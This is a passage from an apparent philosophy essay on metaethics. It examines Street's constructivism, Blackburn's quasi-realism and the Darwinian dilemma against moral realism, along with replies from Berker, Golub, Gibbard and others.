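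How far ordinary moral thought conflicts with Street's view is partly an empirical question. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, reviews experiments in which people read about a disagreement and say whether at least one side must be mistaken. The experimenters count those who say yes as treating the issue as objective. In a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, most participants classed the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue but treated it as objective in only 15 percent of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 percent. Hopster concludes that people treat morality as objective to different degrees on different issues.

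Another study that Hopster cites, by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues in 2011, comes closer to the case of Caligula. Students considered two conflicting opinions of the same act, such as stabbing a passerby to test a knife. They were less inclined to say that at least one opinion had to be wrong when one came from an isolated culture, and less still when it came from extraterrestrials with a very different psychology. This gives some support to Street's suspicion that our confidence depends on imagining people like ourselves. But the students compared opinions about an act, while Street's claim is about what the person who acts has reason to do. Someone may tolerate an alien's opinion and still think that the alien has a reason not to stab anyone.

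Street's concession therefore affects how we treat Caligula less than how we explain that treatment. We want to say that we lock him up because of what he does to people, and Street lets us say so, since our values respond to their suffering. But on her view we can't add that the same suffering should have stopped him.

### Attempts to say more without becoming realists

Some philosophers who share Street's starting point have tried to avoid this result or make it easier to accept. Hopster proposes that objective moral judgments are those that hold across standpoints, rather than those that hold independently of all attitudes. "Cruelty is wrong" could then be objective. But if a coherent Caligula is possible, the judgment doesn't hold from his standpoint. We can restrict the comparison to standpoints that human beings are likely to have, but then we learn nothing about him from it.

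Exapologist would tie reasons to the fundamental values that natural selection gave human beings, so that all members of the species have the reasons that follow from those values. A human Caligula might then have reason to stop, while aliens who hunt humans for sport might not. But it is unclear why a person should be bound by values common in his species if he has none of them himself. Street's theory appealed to an agent's own values because they explained why reasons bind that agent.

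In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure stresses the role of shared history in the development of morality and adds a test of coherence to Humean constructivism. This test may show that many real bigots are incoherent, but it can't show that of an eccentric who is coherent by definition.

Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, accepts that Humean constructivism is relativist and argues that constructivists can deal with Caligula, especially if they adopt non-indexical contextualism, a view from the philosophy of language. A word like "I" is indexical, so two people who say "I am hungry" make different claims. According to non-indexical contextualists, two people who utter the same moral sentence make the same claim, but its truth depends on the standards in force in each speaker's context. So when we say "Caligula ought to stop" and he denies it, we are disagreeing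 about the same claim.

This explains why the exchange feels like a disagreement, but our sentence is still false if the agent's standards determine whether it is true. If the speaker's standards determine that instead, the sentence is true when we say it, but we have given up Street's view that the agent's standpoint settles what the agent has reason to do.

Julia Driver has a more ambitious proposal, which she calls a substantive form of Humean constructivism. She looks for reasons that apply to every social being, rather than to every possible agent as Kantians do, and hopes to derive them from the fact that evaluating is part of a social being's practical point of view. The view remains Humean because our being social is contingent. But Driver denies that this contingency makes our reasons arbitrary in any damaging way. On her view, a social creature can't escape these reasons merely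 by having unusual tastes.

Suppose Caligula needs guards, informants and a treasury. He has to keep some promises, reward loyalty, and care whether his servants think he is reliable. Any social agent is likely to have reasons to do these things, but Caligula's reasons are that they help him torture people. To conclude that he should stop, Driver would have to show that evaluating things with others commits a person to giving some weight to their suffering for its own sake. If she showed this, a coherent Caligula who was also a social evaluator would be impossible. We could still imagine a solitary Caligula who studies people as a hunter studies deer and doesn't care what they think. Driver's argument would apply to nearly everyone we are likely to meet, but not to him.

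### Blackburn's verdict from outside

On Blackburn's view, we can judge Caligula's sensibility worse than ours entirely from outside it, as we can with Ines, because he responds to pain with delight and we think nobody should. We don't need to find a commitment hidden in his standpoint. When we say that he has a reason to stop, we express the view that his victims' pain should matter to him. This claim doesn't imply that he would change his mind if he thought harder, so his coherence doesn't refute it.

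Blackburn doesn't promise an argument that would move a coherent evaluator with alien values either. Some philosophers hope to show that such a person isn't really valuing anything, and they might appeal to an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. If someone says he wants a saucer of mud and can't say what is desirable about having one, we don't understand him. The example seems to show that wanting something involves seeing it as good. If so, values must come before desires, and a theory that starts from attitudes has the order wrong.

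A defender of Blackburn can reply that the man who wants mud is puzzling because his wish is unconnected to anything else we know people want. If he likes the feel of clay, or the smell reminds him of the river where he grew up, we understand him at once, without first having to discover that mud has value independently of anyone's concerns. Parfit's man, on Chappell's reading, is almost as puzzling as the man who wants mud. Caligula is not, because enjoyment of other people's pain is a familiar human motive, even if his devotion to it is not. We therefore can't dismiss Caligula as unintelligible, and have to say that we understand what he values and reject it.

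### The charge of relativism

Blackburn argued in 1999 that quasi-realists can avoid ethical relativism. *Quasi-realism, sensibility theory, and ethical relativism* (Kirchin 2000) describes relativism as the thought that all ways of living are equally good and all ethical judgments equally true. If no argument can move Caligula, his values may seem as good as ours.

His theory lets him reply that, on a minimalist reading of "true", anyone who calls Caligula's judgment as true as ours takes the moral position that approving of torture is no worse than condemning it. We have moral grounds to reject that position. The relativist may say that she was only describing the situation from a neutral point of view. From there she could report that two people have opposite attitudes and that neither can persuade the other, but this doesn't imply that the attitudes are equally good. Björnsson, in *Quasi-Realism,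 Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*, observes that replies like this threaten the traditional way of distinguishing relativists and expressivists from those who think that moral judgments are true or false no matter who makes them.

Blackburn also claimed an advantage over sensibility theorists such as McDowell. He thought their more substantial notion of truth made them vulnerable to relativism. If moral truths are there for people with the right sensibility to detect, a relativist can ask why there shouldn't be another set of truths for people with Caligula's sensibility.

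Kirchin agrees that relativism threatens Blackburn less than it first appears to, but thinks that it "retains some menace". Kirchin also denies that sensibility theorists are worse off, because the threat depends less on truth than Blackburn supposed, and they can answer it in much the same way as he does. This seems right, since McDowell can judge from his own moral outlook that Caligula has a corrupt sensibility, just as Blackburn can. Someone who already denies that both judgments are true may still be uneasy because Caligula could defend his outlook in the same way, and a theory of the word "true" won't remove that worry.

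### Is Blackburn's criticism more than condemnation?

In the interview with Dall'Agnol, Blackburn says that when we moralize we "put pressure on plans, intentions, conducts". But Caligula has no reason, by his own standards, to respond to the pressure of our criticism, and threats might work better. Calling his values mistaken may therefore seem only to express our disapproval in more respectable terms.

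But criticizing Caligula, unlike shouting at him, commits us to something, as any other moral argument does. If we condemn him because his victims suffer and can't escape, we have to explain why we tolerate farms or prisons where the same is true. We might also discover that we have misunderstood what he did and withdraw the charge. The criticism can succeed even if Caligula ignores it, because his guards may be undecided and the same considerations may persuade them to open the cells.

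It is less clear that the criticism adds anything to the dispute between Caligula and us. Like Ines's friend, he can rank our sensibility below his own and call his verdict true. Blackburn can say that Caligula's ranking is wrong and ours is right, but this just applies the original verdict to the rankings. Blackburn doesn't give Caligula's critics any authority that Caligula lacks, beyond the merits of what they care about.

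He would answer that nobody else does either. A realist's argument is no more likely to stop Caligula, who could accept that torture is in fact wrong and enjoy it for that reason. That is a good answer about persuasion. But the realist can also say, without appealing to anyone's attitudes, that Caligula is in error because he values what is bad, and that we don't make this error. To be entitled to say that we don't, the realist has to explain how human beings avoided it, given that our values evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

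## The evolutionary argument against realism and the constructivist answer

Street argues that realists can't explain how human beings avoided Caligula's error. Natural selection had a large influence on human values, so realists have to say how it is related to the moral truths they believe in. According to her Darwinian dilemma, they must either attribute our avoiding the error to luck or rely on bad science.

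### How selection shaped our values

A creature that treated danger as a reason to approach would soon die from a fall or be killed by a predator, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. Creatures that protected themselves and their offspring would leave more descendants. Street thinks this helps to explain why people in very different cultures value their own survival, feel a special duty to their children and want to return favors. Hardly anyone makes the opposite judgments, such as that a favor is a reason to harm whoever did it, though they are easy to state. Chimpanzees also seem to treat grooming or a gift of food as calling for something in return.

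Street thinks our ancestors passed on a tendency more basic than the judgment "Parents ought to care for their children," like the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its chicks. People can reflect on such tendencies and reject them, but if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments probably would have been too. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers mate with the killers soon afterwards. If our ancestors had lived like this, we might think differently about killing stepchildren.

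Shafer-Landau (2012) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* that this history is partly speculative. Even if a belief would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, we may hold it for some other reason. Street admits that the details are uncertain and claims only that her conclusion follows if the general picture is right.

### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

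A realist might say that selection shaped our values without any relation to moral truth. Street compares us in that case to sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides determine their course, so that they could reach it only by luck.

To put rough numbers on this, imagine a thousand possible value systems, exactly one of which is true. Let pᵢ be the probability that system i is the true one, and qᵢ the probability that selection would give us system i. If nothing connects selection with the truth, these probabilities are independent, so:

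P(our values are true) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀q₁₀₀₀

If every system is equally likely to be true, each p is 1/1000. The q's add up to 1, so the total is 1/1000, however strongly selection favored one system. Even if selection was bound to produce parents who love their children, that wouldn't make it more likely that parents ought to love them. If we also count systems that come close to the truth, and fifty of the thousand are close enough, our chance of having one of them is still only 5 percent.

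We don't need to know the moral truth to raise this doubt. In an example from Shafer-Landau, a man announces that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, and we learn that he took the figure from the US trade deficit. We can dismiss his answer without knowing how many fish there are.

A realist may reply that people have spent centuries correcting their evolved values by reasoning. Street answers that reasoning about values means testing some of them against others. If selection distorted all the values we started with, we have been using distorted values to correct other distorted values. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise denies that moral reflection is independent of evolutionary influence.

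Shafer-Landau suggests that we could criticize our partiality to our own group by starting from moral beliefs that don't seem to help anyone reproduce, such as the belief that we should care about distant strangers and future generations. Debunkers, who use the history of a belief to cast doubt on it, may say that concern for strangers grew out of evolved sympathy. Shafer-Landau replies that they have to show this for each such belief, and they haven't. He is right about the burden of proof, but realists still face a problem even if debunkers fail to meet it. A belief that selection didn't shape still has causes, and Street thinks her argument applies to any causal explanation of our values that doesn't appeal to moral truth.

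### Are all value systems equally likely?

The figure of 1/1000 depends on giving every system the same chance. Street compares the realist to someone who enters the New York lottery and insists, with no other evidence, that she has won. Chappell replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works. No draw selected the moral truth, so we need not treat "Pain is bad" and "Pain is good" as equally likely. Chappell thinks "Pain is bad" is overwhelmingly more likely.

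Suppose ten of our thousand systems, including our own, count pain as bad. If we give each of the ten a probability of 9 percent, the other 990 share the remaining 10 percent. Our own system then has a 9 percent chance of being exactly right, and we have a 90 percent chance of being right about pain. If all thousand systems were equally likely, our chance of being right about pain would be only 1 percent. But that 1 percent depends on how we sort the possibilities. If we list just three, that pain is good, bad or neither, and treat them as equally likely, our chance is one in three.

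Street can ask where the 9 percent came from. We are sure that pain is bad partly because selection made us hate it, and a species that loved pain could give the high odds to its own systems. Chappell accepts that this species would reason as we do, but thinks it would start from a falsehood. On this view, we are lucky to have a better starting point, as someone may be lucky to have escaped an upbringing in a cult, but that luck is no reason to distrust our judgment. Chappell seems right that realists needn't regard their own values as probably false. But someone who escaped a cult can often check its teachings against independent evidence, while a realist can support her starting point only with more moral judgments.

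Street has a separate argument about pain, which she treats as the hardest case for her view. Suppose a drug makes a patient with a broken leg enjoy the sensation that used to torment him. If the sensation is still pain, it no longer seems bad in itself. If it has stopped being pain because he no longer minds it, then pain's badness depends partly on our attitude toward it. A realist can accept this and still hold that it is bad to have a sensation one hates, whatever anyone thinks. On that view, the patient's attitude was part of his bad state, but nobody's attitude makes it true that such states are bad.

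### Two explanations of parental care

Realists could instead say that selection led us toward the truth, which Street calls the tracking account. For example, nearly everyone thinks that parents ought to care for their children. On this account, ancestors who thought so had more surviving children because they had grasped a truth about what parents ought to do. Parfit suggested to her that selection may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons, just as it gave giraffes long necks.

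Street prefers the "adaptive link" account. Ancestors who experienced a child's hunger as a reason to feed the child tended to do so, and more of their children survived as a result. The experience linked a situation to a useful response, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. This link would have helped children survive whether or not parents really ought to feed them.

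Street thinks the adaptive link account is the better scientific hypothesis, partly because it doesn't need independent moral truths. It also makes clear how moral judgments helped our ancestors. A creature that doesn't notice a fire may get burned, but it is hard to see how missing a moral truth could harm a creature if its behavior stayed the same. The adaptive link account also explains judgments that many of us now reject. People tend to favor their own group, which would have helped our ancestors because outsiders were less likely to be relatives or to return a favor. To say that this tendency evolved because it tracked a moral truth, defenders of the tracking account would have to accept that outsiders matter less.

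The comparison with fire is also Street's reason for trusting perception. Shafer-Landau objects that our perceptual beliefs are also only a few of the many possible ones, so a calculation that gives each possible belief equal odds would discredit them too. But we have to mention the fire to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that there was one in front of them, whereas we can explain why it helped them to love their children without saying that they ought to.

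The adaptive link account doesn't fully explain why our ancestors evolved judgments as well as motives, if the judgments helped only by motivating them. Berker (2014) raises this problem in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*. Street suggests in a note that judgments allow more flexible behavior than reflexes do, but this doesn't explain why motives alone wouldn't have been flexible enough. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, argues that we don't yet have the evidence to choose between histories of morality that would undermine moral knowledge and histories that wouldn't. This does little to help realists, because Isserow thinks the uncertainty may itself lead to moral skepticism.

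Naturalists seem to have an easier way to defend the tracking account. Suppose that what parents ought to do just is whatever helps their children flourish. Our ancestors could have noticed what helps children flourish, much as they noticed fires. Street replies that we would still have to know that what parents ought to do and what helps their children flourish are the same thing. Realist naturalists hold that they are the same whatever anyone values, but Street argues that we can find this out only by relying on values that selection shaped. The dilemma therefore applies again, this time to how we know that the two are the same.

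### Starting from a moral premise

Berker thinks Street overlooks the possibility that selection might have led us toward true moral judgments without favoring them because they were true. Suppose a friend tells you she plans to stay home sick tomorrow. You believe her, and the next day she stays home. Your belief matches her absence because her plan explains both, even though neither caused the other.

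Defenders of "third-factor" accounts explain moral knowledge in the same way. Feeding children keeps them alive, which explains why selection favored parents who thought they ought to feed them. If survival is good, the same fact also helps make it true that parents ought to feed their children. Berker traces the idea to Robert Nozick, and David Copp and David Enoch, among others, have since used it. With it, realists can accept all of the adaptive link account and add a moral premise.

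In a reply to Copp that Berker quotes, Street says that such an account "merely trivially reasserts the coincidence". The account is supposed to explain why our evolved values match the truth, but it assumes that one of those values is correct. Philosophers descended from lion-like ancestors could likewise say that killing a rival's young helps one's own line to spread, that this is good, and that selection therefore led them to the truth about how to treat stepchildren.

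Parfit thinks Street is asking for the impossible. He compares her to a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. But we could give good evidence that a clock is reliable without knowing the time, by explaining how a radio signal sets it. Street wants an explanation of that kind for our moral judgments.

Street grants that even our explanation of perception is circular in one way. We know about cliffs and predators partly through perception, and we use this knowledge to explain why our ancestors evolved good perception. She thinks this explanation still gives us some reason to trust our eyes. By contrast, someone who sees six chairs in a room and concludes that he must be good at spotting chairs has learned nothing about his eyesight. Street thinks third-factor accounts are uninformative in the same way.

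Berker disagrees, because a third-factor account also combines particular claims into an explanation of how we could be reliable. He adds that the evolutionary story about perception is no more reassuring than the story about the chairs. If a history book of unknown origin included a chapter on how carefully people checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones, that chapter would give us no reason to trust the book.

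The comparison with the book seems too pessimistic about perception, since we can make predictions about what we will see and find that they fail. But Berker is right that a third-factor account explains our reliability if its moral premise is true, though the lion-like people's account would also explain theirs if their premise were true. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that Andrew Moon's version of the reply works only on an externalist view of what defeats a belief. Roughly, on such a view, whether a challenge undermines your belief can depend on facts you have no way to check. We might then be entitled to our premise while the lion-like people weren't entitled to theirs, even if the two situations seemed the same from the inside.

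### How constructivism reverses the explanation

Street agrees that our evolved values match many of our reasons and that this is no coincidence, but she thinks the values explain the reasons rather than the reverse. Selection, along with culture and other influences, gave us concern for our children. That concern survives when we test it against the facts and our other values, so we have reason to care for our children. Our ancestors didn't need to perceive this reason to acquire the concern, because there was no such reason until creatures cared about something.

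On this view, creatures with any of the thousand value systems that selection could have produced would have reasons that followed from their own values. They could still make mistakes, but they wouldn't need luck to be roughly right about their reasons.

The drawback is that different evolved values would have given us different reasons. If we had evolved like lions, a man might have had conclusive reason to kill his stepchildren, provided that none of his deeper values counted against it. A realist can say that he would have been making a terrible mistake. Street can say that we, with our actual values, would have reason to stop him if we met him. Her theory removes the coincidence by accepting that a whole species, like Caligula, could have reason to do things we find abhorrent.

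Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke object that constructivists have to accept claims such as "If I stopped believing that I'm required to feed my children, I wouldn't be required to." Street's theory doesn't imply this, because a father who stops believing he's required to feed his children may still love them, and his love would give him a reason to feed them. But if he lost every value that supported feeding them, he would lose the reason too. Most people think the children's hunger would still be a reason for him to feed them.

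### Can constructivism itself be debunked?

Berker argues that reversing the explanation covers only judgments about one's own reasons, which is less than Street thinks. On Street's theory, whether Ines has reason to donate abroad depends on Ines's values, which are as independent of my mind as any fact a realist believes in. My evolved values might lead me to judge that she has a reason when she has none. If everyone had evolved to have much the same values, I might usually be right about other people's reasons. But people disagree a great deal, and shared human values wouldn't explain how Street can know what reasons a creature with a different evolutionary history has.

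Street can reply that we find out what Ines values by ordinary observation and then use constructivism to work out her reasons. Berker thinks this is a better answer, but it isn't available only to constructivists. A realist who knew that suffering is always a reason to help could observe that people abroad are suffering and infer that Ines has a reason to donate. Both inferences combine an observable fact with a general principle about reasons, and we still need to explain how anyone could know that principle.

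The dilemma therefore applies to constructivism too. We could hold that reasons depend on an agent's deepest values, all of the agent's values added together, the values the agent will have later, or those of the agent's whole species. If there are fifty such theories and we must give them equal odds, Street's has a 2 percent chance of being true. She would rightly refuse to assign the odds this way, but then realists may refuse too. Shafer-Landau makes the similar point that Street doesn't consider that her preference for constructivism might itself owe something to evolutionary pressures.

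Street anticipates this objection in a note. She imagines an alien investigator who understands what reasons are but has completely different values from ours. The investigator could consider the Darwinian dilemma and become an antirealist on the same grounds as Street. If so, antirealism doesn't depend on the particular values that selection gave us.

This is a good reply to the charge that antirealism merely reflects human tastes, but it doesn't show that every investigator would agree. Berker asks us to imagine one who is surer that a coherent Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture people than of anything else about reasons. This alien investigator could understand the whole argument and still conclude that one of its premises must be false. The dilemma also supports, at most, antirealism in general. To reach her own version, Street needs the further rule that deeper values prevail,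 which doesn't seem to follow from what valuing is.

Korman and Locke's work suggests another difficulty. Suppose someone asks a toy fortune-telling ball whether the person she loves also loves her, and believes its answer. When she learns that facts about who loves whom have no effect on the ball, she should stop believing it. Korman and Locke take this to support the rule that you should give up a belief if you think the facts about its subject don't explain it. Constructivists think our values explain the facts about our reasons, not the other way around, so the rule threatens their moral beliefs as well as those of realists.

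Constructivists might compare themselves to a dictator who can make something illegal just by believing that it is. The facts about what is illegal don't explain his belief, but he clearly isn't in the same position as the woman with the toy. So we could relax the rule to allow explanations that run from beliefs to facts. Korman and Locke suggest we may not need to, because the dictator relies on his belief that he has this power, and he believes it because he does have the power, which is itself a fact about the law. For a constructivist to say the same, the truth of constructivism would have to help explain why she believes it. It is no easier to see how it could do that than how a realist's moral truths could explain moral beliefs.

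In *Evolutionary debunking arguments*, Tropman (2014) also concludes that these arguments give constructivism no advantage, and adds that constructivists may have more trouble than realists explaining how our moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

### Two arguments in one

Berker argues that Street conflates two arguments. One does depend on evolution, and concerns how selection could have led us to true moral beliefs. Berker thinks realists can answer it by treating different beliefs differently. They can say that selection led us to some false beliefs, perhaps including the belief that incest is wrong in itself. For other beliefs, such as that our own pain is something to avoid, they can give a third-factor account. They can add that our more abstract beliefs about what makes acts right may be by-products of a general ability to reason.

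According to the other argument, we must show that our moral judgment is reliable without relying on it. We would face this demand even if we had come into existence five minutes ago, so it doesn't depend on evolution. *Old Wine in New Bottles* also traces Street's argument to the Benacerraf–Field challenge to explain reliability, which philosophers first raised about mathematics. The demand applies beyond morality too, because we can't show that perception or inductive reasoning is reliable without using it. Berker thinks the problem may have no solution, but giving up realism doesn't solve it, because a constructivist also has to trust some judgment about what reasons depend on.

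If this is right, neither argument shows that value depends on minds. Berker adds that even a successful dilemma would show only that either realism is false or we have no moral knowledge. Street dismisses moral skepticism as implausible, but a realist may find it just as implausible that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people.

Berker's criticism seems largely correct. If reasons follow from an agent's own values, constructivism explains why our values aren't wildly mistaken, and if survival is good, a third-factor account explains it. We can't learn which of these to believe from the history of our species. The dilemma does show that realists can't explain from biology alone how we came to be right about cruelty when Caligula is wrong. They need to start from a moral premise that he would reject. Blackburn also starts from such premises and says that they would hold whatever anyone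 felt, which is why Street directed a version of the argument at quasi-realists in 2011.

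## Whether the evolutionary argument also defeats quasi-realism

The Darwinian dilemma may still apply to quasi-realists, even though they don't believe in special moral facts that our ancestors could have detected or missed. Blackburn says that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If he is right, a species that evolved to approve of cruelty would be mistaken, and we can ask how our own species came to avoid the mistake.

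### Judging imagined attitudes by our own

A woman who dislikes oysters may accept that she could come to enjoy them, and that they would then be a good choice for her. Disapproval of cruelty doesn't usually work this way. If she imagines a future in which she enjoys watching people torment animals, she disapproves of the torment and probably of her future self. On Blackburn's account, she expresses this disapproval when she says that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it. The people she imagines have different attitudes, but she judges their actions by her current ones. Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, calls such attitudes unconditional.

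Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, states the idea more exactly, using two conditionals that most people would reject:

- If I thought that an act was wrong, it would be wrong.
- If I didn't think that an act was wrong, it wouldn't be wrong.

Quasi-realists treat these conditionals as a policy for forming moral opinions. Someone who followed it would condemn an act if he found that he already condemned it, and excuse it if he found that he didn't, much as a teacher might fail an essay because he remembers disliking it. When we reject the conditionals, we are saying that people should look at the act rather than at their existing attitudes to it.

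Philosophers call this the internal reading of mind-independence, because it makes the claim a moral one, like "Lying is wrong". On the external reading, the claim is about morality and describes how moral facts relate to minds. Blackburn and Gibbard, who also defends quasi-realism, hold that only the internal reading makes sense.

### Street's argument in expressivist terms

In *Mind-Independence without the Mystery* (2011), Street grants quasi-realists their account of what such claims mean. She argues that they still have reason to give up the claim of mind-independence, because expressivists can make sense of the objections to it as well. We can put her argument as four claims that a quasi-realist could make in her own voice:

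1. Cruelty is wrong, and would be wrong even if we had all evolved to approve of it.
2. Selection favored our attitudes because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it could have favored very different ones.
3. If it had, many of our deepest moral beliefs would have been false.
4. So unless something connects the attitudes that selection favored with what is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were mostly right.

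The first and third claims are moral judgments that quasi-realists already accept, and the second is a biological claim, so none of them requires a special kind of moral fact.

Street therefore offers quasi-realists a choice. If they mean as much as realists do by "whatever anyone felt", they need to explain the same coincidence. If they mean less, they may not have to explain it, but they haven't recovered what realists say, which was their aim. She advises them to stop claiming that value is independent of our attitudes. Expressivists can take this advice without changing their account of meaning, since an account of what moral words express doesn't settle whether cruelty would still be wrong if we liked it.

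A quasi-realist might answer that, given minimalism about truth, there is no match between moral belief and truth to explain. Golub points out that minimalists understand "true" in the same way when the subject is temperature. Yet we can sensibly ask why people's beliefs about how hot things are tend to be true, and answer that their skin is sensitive to heat. If minimalism ruled out the question about moral beliefs, it would rule out this one too.

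Christos Kyriacou has tried to debunk expressivism in another way. Expressivists ask what state of mind people express when they call something good, instead of analyzing what goodness is. Kyriacou thinks they are replacing a hard question with an easier one, a habit that psychologists associate with biased judgment. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, reply that expressivists do answer the hard question, rightly or wrongly, when they say that nobody can define "good" in other terms and that the property realists believe in doesn't exist.

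### What a reply may assume

A debunking argument is easy to confuse with a reliability challenge. Sinclair and Chamberlain describe a debunking argument as one that starts from a premise about what does or doesn't explain a set of beliefs and concludes that the beliefs are unjustified or fall short of knowledge. Street draws this conclusion only on the assumption that realism is true. A reliability challenge is the question of why the beliefs are generally true. Failure to answer it may support a debunking argument, but the question itself has no skeptical conclusion.

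The difference affects which premises a reply can use. Anyone who asks why our moral beliefs are generally true has already granted that they are, so the reply may rely on some of them. A debunker hasn't granted this, and Golub notes that realists can't take the truth of their moral beliefs for granted when answering Street's 2006 argument.

Philosophers dispute whether Street is entitled to this restriction. Sinclair and Chamberlain observe that a debunker who says evolution led us away from the moral truth must have some idea of where the truth lies, so opponents can presumably use moral premises too. If the debunker says only that the history of our beliefs undercuts our evidence for them, it is less clear which premises opponents may use. Street's argument seems closer to the second kind, because it is supposed to work whatever the moral truth is. Katia Vavova, in a 2021 article that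 Katzke discusses, traces the whole disagreement between Street and her realist critics to the critics' view, which Street rejects, that they can use obvious moral truths to correct for evolution's influence.

### Do moral facts need the same credentials?

Gibbard replied to Street in *How Much Realism?* (2011), published in the same volume. He distinguishes two kinds of realism that a quasi-realist could imitate. "Vast" realists hold moral facts to the standards we apply to ordinary facts about our surroundings, so we can know moral facts only if science can explain how we track them. Gibbard agrees with Street that this would leave us with no moral knowledge. "Tempered" realists also say that some moral facts are independent of our minds, but they deny that these facts must meet all of these standards. They also deny that the most basic moral truths could be unknowable to us. Gibbard thinks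 quasi-realists should imitate the tempered kind.

Gibbard's account of moral judgment gives him some reason for the lower standard. He thinks that judging that one ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. In earlier work he argued that nobody can plan coherently without trusting their own capacity to plan well. A woman deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud can ask for advice and check the facts, but she has to rely on her own sense of what matters. If she thought it worthless, she couldn't even use it to decide whom to ask. Gibbard and Blackburn, in an unpublished reply to Street, also defend our reliability by appealing to moral judgments we are very confident in. Golub's example is the judgment that nobody can have a reason to torture children for fun.

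Street wouldn't allow that premise, since she wants to know why evolved creatures should be right about such things. The judgment about torture doesn't answer the reliability challenge either, because it gives an example of a true belief, when the question was why so many of our beliefs are true. The point about planning is better, because it doesn't assume that any particular moral belief is correct. But philosophers descended from lion-like ancestors would also have to trust their own capacity to plan, and they would plan to kill their stepchildren. The need for trust explains why we can't stop using our moral judgment, but not why ours is better than theirs.

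Gibbard also thinks that natural properties realize moral concepts, so a quasi-realist might say that goodness, or the natural property that constitutes it, helped cause our evaluative tendencies. If helping those who help us is good, our ancestors' experience of its benefits may be part of why we value it. Golub doubts that this causal story explains why we ended up with the right values, because moral thought helps people to coordinate, and they could have coordinated around other values.

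### Did the problem arrive with the words?

James Dreier tried to show in 2012 that quasi-realists have no coincidence to explain. Golub reconstructs the argument as a story about a language whose speakers can at first describe the world but have no words for expressing their attitudes. They hate cruelty, for instance, and try to prevent it, but can't call it wrong. We then add words a few at a time until they can say that cruelty is wrong, that this is true, and that it would be true even if they felt differently.

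Dreier asks at which stage the coincidence appears. He thinks that at the beginning we can ask the speakers to justify hating cruelty, but they have no match between hatred and fact to explain. The later stages give them new ways to express attitudes they already have, and this can't create a problem about those attitudes. So there is no coincidence at the end either.

Unlike Gibbard's appeal to confident judgments, this argument uses no moral premises, so Street can't object that evolution shaped them. She would instead have to reject Dreier's description of the first stage, and Golub gives her a way to do so. He argues that on the minimalist view quasi-realists themselves accept, the speakers' attitudes are already moral beliefs, even though nobody can yet put them into words. We can therefore already ask why so many of them are true.

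Sinclair and Chamberlain agree with the conclusion but think that Golub's argument blurs a distinction. To think that an attitude is true is to endorse it, which is more than having it. A man who grew up despising actors may still feel contempt when he meets one, although he is convinced that actors don't deserve it. Since the attitudes people have may differ from those they would endorse, it makes sense to ask why the two tend to agree. The question doesn't depend on having a word for "true". This seems a good answer to Dreier if his first speakers can reflect on their attitudes at all. If they can't, the problem still arises, though perhaps only once speakers begin to reflect.

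Dreier himself was not entirely satisfied, because he wanted to know why quasi-realists should escape a problem that realists face. He tentatively suggested that they escape it because they can explain what moral thoughts are without mentioning moral facts.

### Explaining reliability with moral premises

Golub accepts the reliability challenge and thinks quasi-realists can meet it. Evolution gave us a tendency to dislike pain and to value returning favors, and since pain is bad and reciprocity is good, it isn't surprising that many of our moral beliefs are true. Quasi-realists can add that people judge better when they know the facts, think carefully and have had a good upbringing. This answer resembles the realists' third-factor reply, and it explains many true beliefs with a few general connections, whereas Gibbard's reply only gave examples.

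Critics will ask why the tendencies that selection gave us happen to be good ones. Golub answers with his Negative Functional Thesis, that moral concepts don't have the function of tracking facts of any kind. Our senses evolved to detect features of our surroundings, so we expect an account of how they do it. If moral thought evolved for something else, such as coordinating what people do, we are wrong to expect a similar account of how it detects moral facts.

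Golub contrasts morality with astrology. Astrologers don't detect astrological facts either, because there are none. But astrological thinking plausibly comes from abilities that serve to track things, such as the ability to find the causes of events. So it is fair to ask astrologers how the planets' influence reaches them, and their inability to answer counts against their view. Golub thinks it isn't fair to ask the same of people who condemn cruelty.

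Street already concedes much of this in her adaptive link account. She uses the evolutionary history to argue that realists need a tracking explanation, while Golub uses the same history to argue that we shouldn't ask for one.

Golub seems right that we can't criticize moral thought for failing at a function it never had. But although a clock painted on a restaurant wall purely as decoration can't be broken, we can still ask whether it shows the right time, and we would be surprised if it did. Similarly, once quasi-realists say that some attitudes are correct whatever anyone feels, we can ask whether attitudes that evolved for another purpose are the correct ones. We could answer using the premises that pain is bad and reciprocity is good, but Street's argument excludes premises of that kind.

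Golub also considers whether our success would be too fragile to count as reliability. He replies that the moral facts couldn't easily have been different, because if reciprocity is valuable, it is necessarily valuable. Our beliefs couldn't easily have been very different either, because ancestors with a similar evolutionary history would have passed on similar tendencies. This is a fair answer to the worry, but the lion-like philosophers could give it too. Their history might be just as stable, and they would regard their own basic principles as necessary.

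Sinclair and Chamberlain think that quasi-realists can explain more than Golub allows if we ask a slightly different question. Golub asks why our actual moral beliefs are generally true, whereas they ask why our moral beliefs would generally be true if we formed them through well-informed, impartial reflection. Many of our actual beliefs could be false without affecting this second question. A quasi-realist can therefore admit that selection biased us toward our own group and still defend the judgments we would make after such reflection.

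Their explanation has three steps:

1. Whether something is right or wrong generally depends on certain non-moral features, such as whether it causes pain or helps people to survive.
2. Well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes us aware of these features.
3. When we become aware of them in this way, we generally form appropriate moral beliefs in response.

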